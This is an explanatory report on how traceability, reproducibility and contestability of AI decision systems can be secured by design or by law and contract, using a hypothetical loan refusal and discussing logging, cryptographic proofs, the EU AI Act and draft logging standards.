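# Technical enforcement of traceability, reproducibility and challengeability in AI systems

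## What do traceability, reproducibility and challengeability mean, and what is technical enforcement?

Banks, public agencies and employers use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit or a job. Three properties of these systems determine what anyone can do about a decision afterwards. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how the system produced an output, including the version, data and approvals involved. Reproducibility is the ability to rerun a decision and get the same output, exactly or within a stated tolerance. Challengeability, which much of the literature calls contestability, is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision by taking it to someone who can change it. An organisation can promise all three in a contract or policy. Technical enforcement means building them into the system, so that a breach is impossible or leaves evidence.

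Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of $15,000. The bank runs her file through software it licenses from a vendor. The software sends her bank statements to a large language model (a system that generates text piece by piece) hosted by a third company. The language model labels her income "stable" or "irregular". The vendor's scoring model combines this label with her salary, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that she will repay. The bank lends only if this probability is above 0.80. Hers is 0.76, so the bank refuses. Eight months later she disputes the refusal because she believes the software misread her statements.

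The model company and the vendor are providers here: each develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The bank, which uses the result, is the deployer. None of them sees the whole decision. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for a firm's limited view beyond its own contractual partners. For example, each firm in the chain can add instructions to the language model but, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out, can see only the ones it wrote. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a downstream firm also cannot probe the upstream model as it would its own, so it has to build its explanation from whatever explanations it receives. If the woman asks why her income counted as irregular, the bank must ask the vendor, and the vendor may not know.

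### Weights, versions, temperature, hashes and signatures

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Running the trained model on an input is called inference. When the developer trains the model further, the weights change and the result is a new version, though its name may stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish a family name such as "GPT-5", which covers a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which refers to one fixed version. They tracked one name, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A bank that logged only that name could not tell which release had read the statements.

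The output also depends on chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software then draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely fragments. If the model gives "stable" a probability of 73% and "irregular" 27% at temperature 1, the same weights, given the same statements, would produce "irregular" for this applicant's income in about one run out of four. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 88% to 12%, and close to 0 the software picks "stable" almost every time.

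Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its documentation that even then "the results will not be fully deterministic". One cause is a lack of batch invariance, meaning that an output can depend on how many other requests the server processes at the same time. Some newer models do not offer the setting. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

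Two tools from cryptography help with identity. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always yields the same value, changing a comma yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. Azarang (2026) explains in *From Traceability to Justifiability* that people maintain a label by convention, so it can stop matching the thing it names, whereas a hash changes whenever the thing does.

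A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature with that key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly this content. It does not show that the content is true, since a vendor can sign a false log entry.

### How the three properties come apart

To trace the refusal, someone must be able to establish in month eight which statements the software sent, which instructions the bank and the vendor had added, which version of the language model answered and under which settings, which label it returned, how the scoring model reached 0.76, and who at the bank approved the 0.80 threshold. A version number covers little of this because, according to Azarang, instructions, retrieved documents, tools and runtime settings shape behaviour as well as the model version, and each can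 change independently of the source code.

Definitions of traceability vary in scope. A draft European standard on logging gives a legal definition, while the international standard for software life cycles, which Azarang quotes, defines it only as the extent to which relationships can be established between items such as requirements and tests. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a broader definition that covers how the system worked, how it was created and for what purpose. Under any of these definitions, a system can have plenty of records and still not be traceable. Azarang describes a software pipeline that had a full evaluation suite and a gate that could block a release, but the field that should have identified the evaluated system was empty in all fourteen records.

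A complete record is not enough to run the decision again. Suppose the language model was gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the bank refused the loan in mid-April 2026. OpenAI, the model's developer, has set its shutdown for December 11, 2026, so a dispute eight months after the refusal would arrive a few days too late. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and may arrange dedicated capacity for some customers afterwards. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice on its *Model deprecations* page, after which requests to the old model fail. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support, but a bank cannot rerun a decision on archived weights if it cannot send them requests. Abraham and Bucknall make the related point that controlling the temperature and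 the "seed" that fixes the random draw reduces variation within one snapshot but does not keep the snapshot in service.

The tolerance matters in a case as close as this one. If repeated runs score the woman between 0.74 and 0.78, she is refused every time. If they range from 0.74 to 0.83, she was refused partly by luck. A sensible tolerance therefore depends on how far the score is from the threshold, and she could not tell from a general figure for the model's stability which situation she was in.

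Suppose the bank has archived everything and gets 0.76 on every run. That shows the result is consistent, but if the file contained another customer's overdrafts, every run repeats the mistake. And if the bank's complaints desk can't reopen a case, she can do nothing with the result. Conversely, a branch manager with authority to lend could take a fresh look at her statements and approve the loan without any log or rerun, but nobody would then find out what had gone wrong or how many other applicants it had affected.

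Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability by the information the person receives, which must give her a basis for demanding that the bank revoke its refusal. They require evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and distinguish it from the stronger evidence that would overturn the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) concentrates on procedure, namely whether she can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. Challengeability as defined above requires both the evidence and the procedure, because someone must review her evidence, and without it the reviewer has little reason to depart from the score.

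Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show where such evidence can come from. They write the decision as a rule: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here x̃ is the data that the bank holds about the applicant, p̂ is the trained model's estimate of the probability that she will repay, and τ is the threshold, which expresses how much risk the bank accepts. Three kinds of evidence can overturn the result by the bank's own standards:

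- The data are wrong, and the corrected data would lead to a different decision.
- Other models with equally good support disagree about her, so the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice between them.
- The bank overlooked some further fact about her that would have reversed the decision.

She can show the first only if she or her reviewer can see x̃ as it stood on the day, which requires traceability. To show the second, someone has to run her file through other models. The three properties are separate, but a challenge that needs evidence usually depends on traceability and reproducibility.

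### Transparency and explanation

People often use "transparency" and "explainability" for all of this. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. A bank can publish a long description of its lending model without keeping a record of any single refusal. Publishing the source code would not supply that record. In *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and Zweig call it a misunderstanding that access to code is necessary or sufficient for understanding how a system behaves. The code that trains a model usually omits settings that shape the result, and an outsider can often learn more by testing the finished model on artificial cases.

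An explanation can make a decision understandable without helping anyone contest it. A counterfactual explanation, which is a popular kind, might tell a rejected loan applicant that the bank would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Huang and Grote classify this advice as recourse. It helps her succeed next time, on the assumption that the refusal was correct. To challenge the refusal, she would need different counterfactuals, such as whether the decision would have changed if her race or sex had been different, and the bank has no incentive to volunteer those. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so a lender can choose the ones that suit it. Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, discuss this practice as "explanation hacking".

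Freiesleben and colleagues are even more sceptical of explanations as evidence. If an explanation shows that a loan applicant would have had a better chance by asking for a larger loan, that looks absurd and suggests that the model makes errors on cases close to hers. It does not show that the model erred on hers. Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful, at least about discrimination. They think that if changing only her race would have changed the outcome, this alone can justify demanding a review. The two positions are compatible, because Freiesleben and colleagues are concerned with whether the model's prediction was accurate, and Huang and Grote with whether the bank was entitled to use race at all.

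### What accountability adds

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case the actor is the bank, and behind it the vendor and the model company. The forum could be an internal reviewer, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but often obtain redress.

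Each property supports a different part of this relationship. Traceability supports the explanation, because the bank cannot give an honest account of what its software did in April without records from April. Reproducibility supports the questioning, because the forum can test the bank's account by running the decision again, perhaps with one input corrected. Hauer and colleagues make much the same distinction between disclosures, which let the actor explain, and inspection mechanisms, which let the forum "ask questions" and "judge". Challengeability gets the individual case judged and makes a consequence possible. For the applicant, the most important consequence is probably a corrected decision. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reports a classification of remedies that includes this kind of redress, along with compensation, sanctions on those responsible and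 guarantees that the failure will not recur.

Bovens's definition also explains why transparency is not enough for accountability. Information can be published without going before any particular forum, and without anyone having to answer questions about it. Even a perfect log has the same limitation. Law, contract or an organisation's own rules have to create the obligation to answer and the forum's power to impose consequences.

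### Four ways to secure a property

Promises and technical enforcement are opposite ends of a scale, with steps in between. With a bare promise, you rely entirely on someone's word. The vendor's promise to keep logs for two years and the version name that a model company returns with each answer are both at this end of the scale at present. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models to developers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify which model had responded.

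A record that exposes a breach does more. A cashier can still tear a page out of a receipt book with numbered pages, but the gap in the numbers shows that a page is missing. The digital counterpart is a tamper-evident log, in which hashes link the entries so that later alterations can be detected. Such a log protects integrity, meaning that the recorded entries are unaltered. It does not by itself secure completeness, meaning that every relevant event was recorded, because a cashier who never writes the receipt leaves no gap. An independent record, written by a party the bank does not control, can help with completeness.

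A checkable proof lets a sceptic verify a calculation instead of looking for signs of misconduct, much as a diner can add up an itemised bill instead of trusting the waiter's arithmetic. The model company might supply a cryptographic proof that the weights it had committed to in advance, by publishing their hash, produced the label "irregular" from the woman's statements. She or an expert acting for her could check the proof without seeing the weights. The check would cover only the calculation, so it would not reveal that somebody had uploaded another customer's statements, just as adding up the bill would not reveal a dish the diner never ordered.

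The strongest form of technical enforcement is a design that makes it impossible to break the rule. A microwave oven, for example, cuts its power when the door opens, so nobody has to remember to switch it off first. Similarly, a lending system could hold back every refusal letter until it has confirmed that the full record is stored in the log, or until it has opened a route to a reviewer who can change the outcome.

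More technical content does not always mean better protection. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes a shift in computer science associated with Weitzner and colleagues. Privacy engineering had concentrated on preventing unauthorised access to data, and they proposed systems that make leaks easy to trace, so that existing law could punish whoever was responsible. Such systems deliberately provide only the record and leave enforcement to the courts. Prevention also has a weakness in the loan case, because the bank or its vendor controls the software and can release a version without the lock. The applicant then has to rely on a promise that they won't do this, or on a record that would show if they did.

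## What are the arguments for system design, and for contracts and policy?

The argument for securing traceability, reproducibility and challengeability through system design rests on the premise that a promise works only if someone can detect a breach and has the means to act on it. A bank that promises to keep full records of its loan decisions will probably keep them if a regulator inspects them every year and can fine it, but if nobody ever checks, the bank faces no penalty for breaking its promise. The argument for contracts and policy rests on the premise that code enforces only what somebody specified, while duties such as fairness or giving good reasons need judgement about each case.

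Few people on either side deny the other side's premise. They disagree about which problem does more damage in practice.

### Why a promise needs a way to detect its breach

System design mostly raises the chance that a breach is noticed, while contracts and law determine what happens next. Suppose the vendor in the loan case saves $200,000 a year by not keeping the logs that its contract requires. The bank has a 5% chance of noticing and, if it does, a 40% chance of winning $2 million in compensation. The vendor's expected cost is 0.05 × 0.4 × $2,000,000 = $40,000, which is less than it saves. If the software made missing logs obvious, the chance of noticing would rise to 100% and the expected cost to $800,000. But if the bank had no realistic way to enforce the contract, the expected cost would be zero even if the missing logs were obvious.

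The calculation leaves out professional pride and reputation, which lead many vendors to keep promises that nobody checks. But reputation, too, suffers only when somebody discovers a broken promise.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) applied similar reasoning to AI companies. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders could rarely check whether a company followed them. The paper called for developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test with evidence and argument. For example, a bank's claim that one model version scored every application in April is verifiable if the records exist, while a claim that it treats applicants fairly is too vague to test.

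Their proposals include audit trails and outside auditors, who could examine trade secrets and personal data that a company cannot publish. They accept that nobody can verify some important claims, and that governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) adds that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences. Hiring an auditor therefore doesn't remove the need for detection and consequences, because someone must be able to catch a careless auditor.

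### The proposal in *Accountable Algorithms*

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair. Making the bank publish its code may therefore not be enough to detect a breach, and may not be needed.

It is insufficient partly because reading code is a poor way to find faults. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software that anyone could read. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it has learned. Hauer and colleagues consider testing the finished system more informative, but a test can reveal one fault without ruling out others. A lending model with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ possible applicants. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years. There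 is also a more basic limit. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A programmer can still write a particular program so that the property is provable, which is why Kroll and colleagues want designers to plan for accountability from the start.

Published code also does not show the applicant whether the bank used that code in her case. Ordinary logs do not prove it either, because whoever controls the files can rewrite them. Random selection is even harder to check, because an official who runs a lottery by computer can rerun it until a favoured name comes up, and the final run will look as legitimate as any other. The paper's main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards a limited number of visas at random. Disclosure can also do harm, since tax cheats who know which signs trigger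 an audit will avoid them.

Kroll and colleagues propose that systems should instead be able to demonstrate "procedural regularity", which requires four guarantees:

- The operator used the same rule for every decision.
- The operator fixed and recorded the full rule before knowing whom it would affect.
- A reviewer can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs.
- No interested party controls any random choice that affects the decision.

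The bank could provide these guarantees without publishing its model. It could use cryptographic commitments, which fix a secret rule in advance, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that the bank followed the rule without revealing it. The applicant would then have evidence that the scoring rule and the 0.80 threshold existed before she applied, and that they produced her refusal. The aim is to ensure that evidence exists when someone reviews the decision later, not to replace courts or regulators.

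*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) presents a method for automatically checking whether a protocol identifies every party that misbehaves, and applies it to Kroll's protocol and others. The paper defines misbehaviour as a deviation from the protocol that causes a security violation, so a bank that follows a bad rule exactly does not count as misbehaving.

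### Software already sets rules

Another argument for design is that software constrains people whether or not anyone thinks of it as regulation. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000) described code as the regulator of life online. For example, a website for adults could ask visitors for a digital certificate that shows only that they are over 18, or for one that reveals their name, address and citizenship. Whoever chooses between these designs decides how much privacy visitors get, even if no legislature has considered the matter.

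Reidenberg had made a related argument in 1998, in an article that Grimmelmann (2005) calls the most important precursor of Lessig's. Kaminski (2023) recounts in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* that Reidenberg treated technology as a distinct regulatory force but also expected law to develop in response to human needs.

Lessig sees a role for law as well as design, because the people who write code respond to incentives. In 1999 users learned that RealJukebox, a program for copying and downloading music, had been secretly reporting on the contents of their hard disks to the company behind it. Lessig thought that a technical standard could help, but that the law could also treat the data as the user's property and the secret collection as theft. Incentives are also a problem when a bank would rather not produce evidence against itself. Kroll and colleagues suggest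 that governments could require companies either to use the technical tools or to disclose their code and inputs, at least to courts. If so, design relies on law to get companies to adopt it.

### A consistent rule can still be unfair

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good, but they think designers can also show, for instance, that a lending system ignores race. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than from code, so constraints set in advance cannot guarantee that a system is unbiased. A model that never sees an applicant's race may still learn from addresses or job histories that reflect past discrimination.

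Kroll and colleagues also give a legal reason for addressing discrimination at the design stage. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The US Supreme Court ruled that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable before it discards results for this reason. The Court did not object to designing a fairer exam beforehand. Kroll and colleagues infer that building non-discrimination into a system is legally safer than correcting its results afterwards. This is a good reason to act early, but someone still has to decide what counts as fair treatment before a designer can build it in.

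### Who decides what the code should do?

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that programmers "routinely change the substance of rules" when they translate government policy into software. Colorado's public benefits system, for example, contained distorted versions of the policies it was supposed to apply. Its programmers had in effect made new policy without the authority or expertise to do so, and the public had no chance to comment.

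Policy can also change to suit the software. Citron cites a legal services official who said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. An agency that wants everything enforceable by code may give up rules that require discretion, even where discretion would produce better decisions.

Citron also doubted that ordinary hearings could correct the errors. Hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right, a presumption that also matters in the Post Office Horizon case. An expert could explain what the software had done, but US courts decide how much procedure a hearing requires by weighing costs against benefits. If the analysis costs $100,000 and each wrongly refused benefit is worth $2,000, no single claim justifies the expense, even if the same fault has cost 500 people $1 million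 in total. Citron therefore proposed replacing part of the contest between claimant and agency with systematic quality control of the software.

Her examples also support the case for system design. The Colorado and Texas benefits systems did not keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each step, so even a hearing officer who doubted the computer could not have checked how it reached a decision. Good procedure required a record that only a change to the software could provide.

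### Incomplete contracts and incomplete specifications

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every possible situation. Nobody can foresee everything, and some things that matter to the parties are too hard to prove in court to be worth including. The bank's contract might require the vendor to keep logs for two years without covering what happens if the model company withdraws the language model after eight months. The parties would then have to renegotiate, argue over a general term such as "reasonable care", or ask a court to decide.

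Public rules have similar gaps. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) rates the coverage of AI traceability in US defence purchasing policy as "Partial". The policy requires continuous cybersecurity work but does not clearly require a plan for linking dataset versions, training settings, models and deployed configurations from one release to the next.

A software specification, which describes what a program must do, can be incomplete for the same reasons. Kroll and colleagues point out that many gaps in legislation are deliberate. Legislators may be unable to agree on details, want room for unexpected circumstances, or want to see which approach works. A commentary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on Citron's article observes that the programmers who translate the law into code end up filling these gaps.

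A gap in a contract can stay open until a dispute arises, when people who know the facts can decide what to do. But a program has to produce some result for every case it processes, even if only an error message, so its programmers fill the gap in advance, sometimes without noticing. Every case that falls in the gap is then treated the same way until somebody changes the code.

Suppose the bank's policy requires "reasonably steady" income, and a programmer takes this to mean that no month may fall more than 30% below the yearly average. A teacher who earns $5,000 a month for ten months and nothing in July and August averages $4,167 a month, so both summer months fail the test. A loan officer would recognise a school salary, but the software would label every such teacher's income "irregular". A proof of procedural regularity would still correctly show that the bank had treated them all alike.

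Designers can reduce this problem. Kroll and colleagues recommend that lawmakers combine broad standards with narrow, checkable rules, state the software's purpose, and set dates on which its authority expires unless someone reviews it. They advise programmers to build systems that a court can review, not just ones that meet the specification. The bank's programmer could also send files with unusual income patterns to a loan officer. It is easy to require this review but much harder to specify what the officer should conclude.

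### Management programmes and the purpose of records

An essay in The Regulatory Review extends this argument by treating responsible AI as a continuing management programme, with staff, training, oversight and maintenance. In the same way, smoke detectors protect people only if the building also has an evacuation plan and a way to fight the fire. The essay classes safety and legal compliance as "non-functional" properties, which are general assessments of a system's performance and do not correspond to any one test. In its example, software ranks women's job applications lower because the employer has promoted fewer women in the past, and adjusting the rankings would not address the promotion problem.

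However, people outside an organisation have to take its management programme on trust. A loan applicant, for example, cannot tell whether a bank's monitoring team is diligent or exists only on paper. The essay itself accepts that technical requirements for traceability could help such programmes.

Programmes can cover conduct that a system's own controls miss. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that one participant saw a "significant issue" in colleagues copying AI-generated content into their work without recording its source. If a loan officer pastes a customer's statements into a personal chatbot account, the bank's lending system won't record it. The bank could block some of these services, but it would also need rules, training and attentive managers.

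Kroll, lead author on *Accountable Algorithms*, later focused more on what a system is for. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that people should judge systems by their fitness for a purpose, and that policy should make developers document their assumptions and their reasons for thinking a system adequate. A credit model might learn to treat well-dressed borrowers as more creditworthy because they earn more. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a lender should reject such a model during validation. A perfect log would accurately record that the model used clothing, but would not show that using it was a mistake.

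Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* applies the same idea to records, which should connect a system's mechanical operation to the goals of governance and the human decisions behind it. Kroll also finds gaps between what this requires and the tools that practitioners have. According to Azarang, nothing in software records shows whether a decision was justified. In the loan case, the record should include the bank's reason for choosing a threshold of 0.80. Software can block a model's release until someone enters that reason, but it takes a competent reviewer to notice if the reason is bad.

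### Predictions that later evidence can test

Each position accepts part of the other, so a system with both good logs and good supervision does not help to choose between them. Cases where either the logs or the supervision change, but not both, are more informative.

| What happens | Prediction from the argument for design | Prediction from the argument for contracts and policy |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation starts keeping tamper-evident or independent records, but regulators and courts gain no new powers | Breaches become rarer or come to light sooner | Little changes, because nobody reads the records or acts on them |
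| A regulator gains powers to inspect and fine, but organisations still control their own records | Serious breaches stay hidden, because inspectors see what the organisation shows them | Compliance improves, because organisations expect to answer for their conduct |
| Investigators look into a serious failure | They find that the operator departed from its stated rule, or they cannot establish which rule it applied | They find that the software followed its specification and the specification was wrong |
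| People who appeal get complete records, but reviewers gain no time or authority | More appeals succeed | About as many appeals succeed as before |

Investigations of past failures are the easiest of these to find, but they may understate the value of design. When an organisation keeps poor records, outsiders are less likely to discover a failure, and investigators are less likely to reach a firm conclusion about it. Laws that require a technical control are also hard to interpret, because their success could be due to the control or to legal enforcement. Separating the two effects would require knowing whether conduct gets worse when the control is missing but enforcement continues, or when the control works but enforcement lapses.

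## What do laws, contracts and company policies secure on their own?

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, including software that scores people for credit or screens job applicants, to be able to keep logs automatically. A vendor can still build a system without this design feature, so the rule relies on inspectors and fines. But once a system has the feature, the record of a decision no longer depends on someone remembering to write it down.

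### What the AI Act requires of a log

*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. It gives three purposes for the logs, and helping someone dispute a decision is not one of them. The logs should help identify when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially since its assessment, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

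The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. A similar list for lending might include the applicant's statements, the label, the version of each model and the threshold, but Article 12 has no such list, so the vendor has to work out which events matter for the three purposes. A vendor that logged every score but not the instructions behind it could argue that it had complied.

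Article 12 also doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident or anyone besides the vendor to hold a copy. The vendor can write the log, store it and control who reads it.

Two other articles require logs to be kept. Article 19, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers, and Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to deployers. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their own control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection law, set a different period. Under a separate rule, banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires of them.

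These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and toys. The law firm Cooley puts the delays at 16 and 12 months. The European Union said the main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. A law that orders a design feature therefore also needs a technical description of what companies must build and people in government who can check it.

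If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only after a significant change to its design. One unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, but a bank's older systems have no such deadline.

### Would the logs still exist in the loan case?

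If the bank in the loan example operates in the EU, the Act's logging rules cannot help the woman when she disputes the refusal in December. The bank refused her application in mid-April 2026, long before those rules start to apply.

In a 2028 version of the case, the bank refuses her on 14 April and she complains on 14 December. If the vendor keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum, it can delete the record of her application on 14 October, two months before she complains. She would also have to show that the rules cover the vendor's system, which was already in use in 2026. The vendor will have had to replace the language model at some point, because model companies retire old versions. Lawyers could argue about whether a replacement after December 2027 counts as a significant change to the design.

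The applicant can reasonably argue that six months is too short a time to keep a credit system's logs, because the period must suit the system's purpose and people may take longer than that to discover a mistake. But she would be arguing this after the vendor had deleted the log. A regulator could require a longer period in advance, which would help later applicants more than her.

The bank's own records would probably last longer, because financial services law governs them, so the bank might still have the application, the score of 0.76 and the threshold of 0.80. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with financial services law and found that the Act's duties on logs and monitoring complement what banks must already do. Some financial rules, such as those of the US Securities and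 Exchange Commission, also specify how firms must store records.

Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* explains that a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is generally both provider and deployer, while one that buys a system is usually only the deployer. A bank that built everything itself would keep all the logs under one set of rules. When it buys parts of the system from a vendor and a model company that are not banks, the logs are split among firms with different duties.

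The model company may have no duty to keep logs under these articles. Article 19 applies to the provider of the high-risk system, which is the vendor. The model company only supplies a component, and neither the vendor nor the bank controls the logs on the model company's servers. On this reading, nobody has to keep the record that would show which version of the language model processed the woman's statements.

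### What the technical standards add

Because Article 12 is short, much depends on the standards that fill in the details. If a company follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then show that it meets those requirements.

Two logging standards are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as the technical foundation and the European one, prEN 18229-1, as the link between the technical work and the AI Act.

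The European draft, part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability in general as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history". It adds a narrower meaning for Article 12, under which the logs must allow enough of the system's functioning to be reconstructed for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

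This definition concerns the system rather than any single decision. Suppose the approved version of the lending software, used for its approved purpose, mistook the woman's rent payments for gambling debts. The logs could satisfy the definition without helping anyone find the mistake. The definition also leaves out the applicant and the bank, which would have to answer her complaint.

The draft is more demanding than an ordinary list of events because it also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. A log could then show that a loan officer was due to review an application and never did. The draft defines "integrity" as both accuracy and completeness, which differs from how this report uses the word. A vendor's claim that its logs have integrity could therefore mean only that nobody has altered the entries, or also that none are missing.

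The draft also bases log retention on the harm a system could cause. The provider first identifies the hazardous situations that its system could cause and considers whether the resulting harm would be irreversible. If so, it must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, if software misses a tumour in a scan and the patient learns of the error three years later, a log kept for only six months would be gone, but one kept under this rule should still exist.

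The rule might not help the loan applicant. CEN defines harm to include economic interference with a person's fundamental rights, even if the person is unaware of it, but a vendor might consider the refusal reversible because the bank can still lend her the money in December. She would disagree if she needed the loan for a car to reach a new job and the employer has since hired someone else. The vendor makes this assessment before it sells the system, and if it decides the harm is irreversible, it has to store more data for longer.

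Neither standard is finished. CEN opened its draft for comment on 28 May 2026 and lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. ISS (2026), Serbia's standards body, records a 12-week ballot on that draft. Voting on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) ended on 10 February 2026, and according to Smith the standard had reached the final draft stage by June. Its European version is due on 14 June 2027. If both are published on schedule, companies will have about six months to apply them before the first deadline.

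VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the international draft. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention all trigger logging. The logs must record details of errors, including their severity and how the system recovered, along with context such as timestamps and component identifiers. These details would help an engineer investigate a crash, but a language model that misreads a bank statement produces no error code, and the software continues as if the label were correct.

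The international draft does not prescribe a fixed format, so it can suit many kinds of system, but the bank, vendor and model company could each keep compliant logs that are hard to match up. Without a shared identifier for the woman's application, an investigator may have to compare times and guess which of several thousand requests was hers. The draft also requires third parties seeking access to have permission and be able to guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion. An auditor could probably meet these conditions more easily than a rejected applicant.

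The British standards body BSI had published the standard for managing AI development by July 2026, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*. The standard covers the quality management system that the AI Act requires providers to document, including risk management, validation and oversight. So a vendor can follow a published standard for organising its staff and procedures, but the standards for its logs are still drafts.

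People outside the standards bodies may also find it hard to influence these choices. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, asked the Commission for more transparency about how standards organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Citron's concern about programmers who make policy without public comment applies here too, because the people who define traceability help decide whose questions must be answerable from the logs.

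### Laws that rely on documents, reports and audits

Several US states regulate the companies that build the most powerful models mostly by requiring them to publish documents and report serious problems. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the payments news site The Paypers, summarises two of these laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

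Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

These laws target the risks of frontier models, so they would do little to help the loan applicant. They are likely to cover only one of the three firms in her case, the model company, and a misread bank statement is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. None of the duties described above requires the company to record which version produced a particular answer.

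A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its stated commitments, much as Brundage and colleagues recommended. A 72-hour reporting deadline can bring an incident to a regulator's attention before the company routinely deletes its logs. Whistleblower protection can bring out facts that the company's records omit. For example, an engineer can report that her team switched off logging for a week, even though the log contains nothing about it.

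Incident reports depend on the company noticing the problem and classifying it as serious. Audits reduce this dependence because someone else examines the evidence. But if the developer decides what to record, the auditor may see records that are well kept but incomplete. The Illinois audits should eventually provide some evidence on how much this matters.

### What contracts can add

Contracts can go beyond the law, and the AI Act now requires some of them. Under the revised Article 25, the vendor and the model company must "by written agreement, specify the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". The European Union has also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty will apply to credit systems from December 2027, as will the logging duties.

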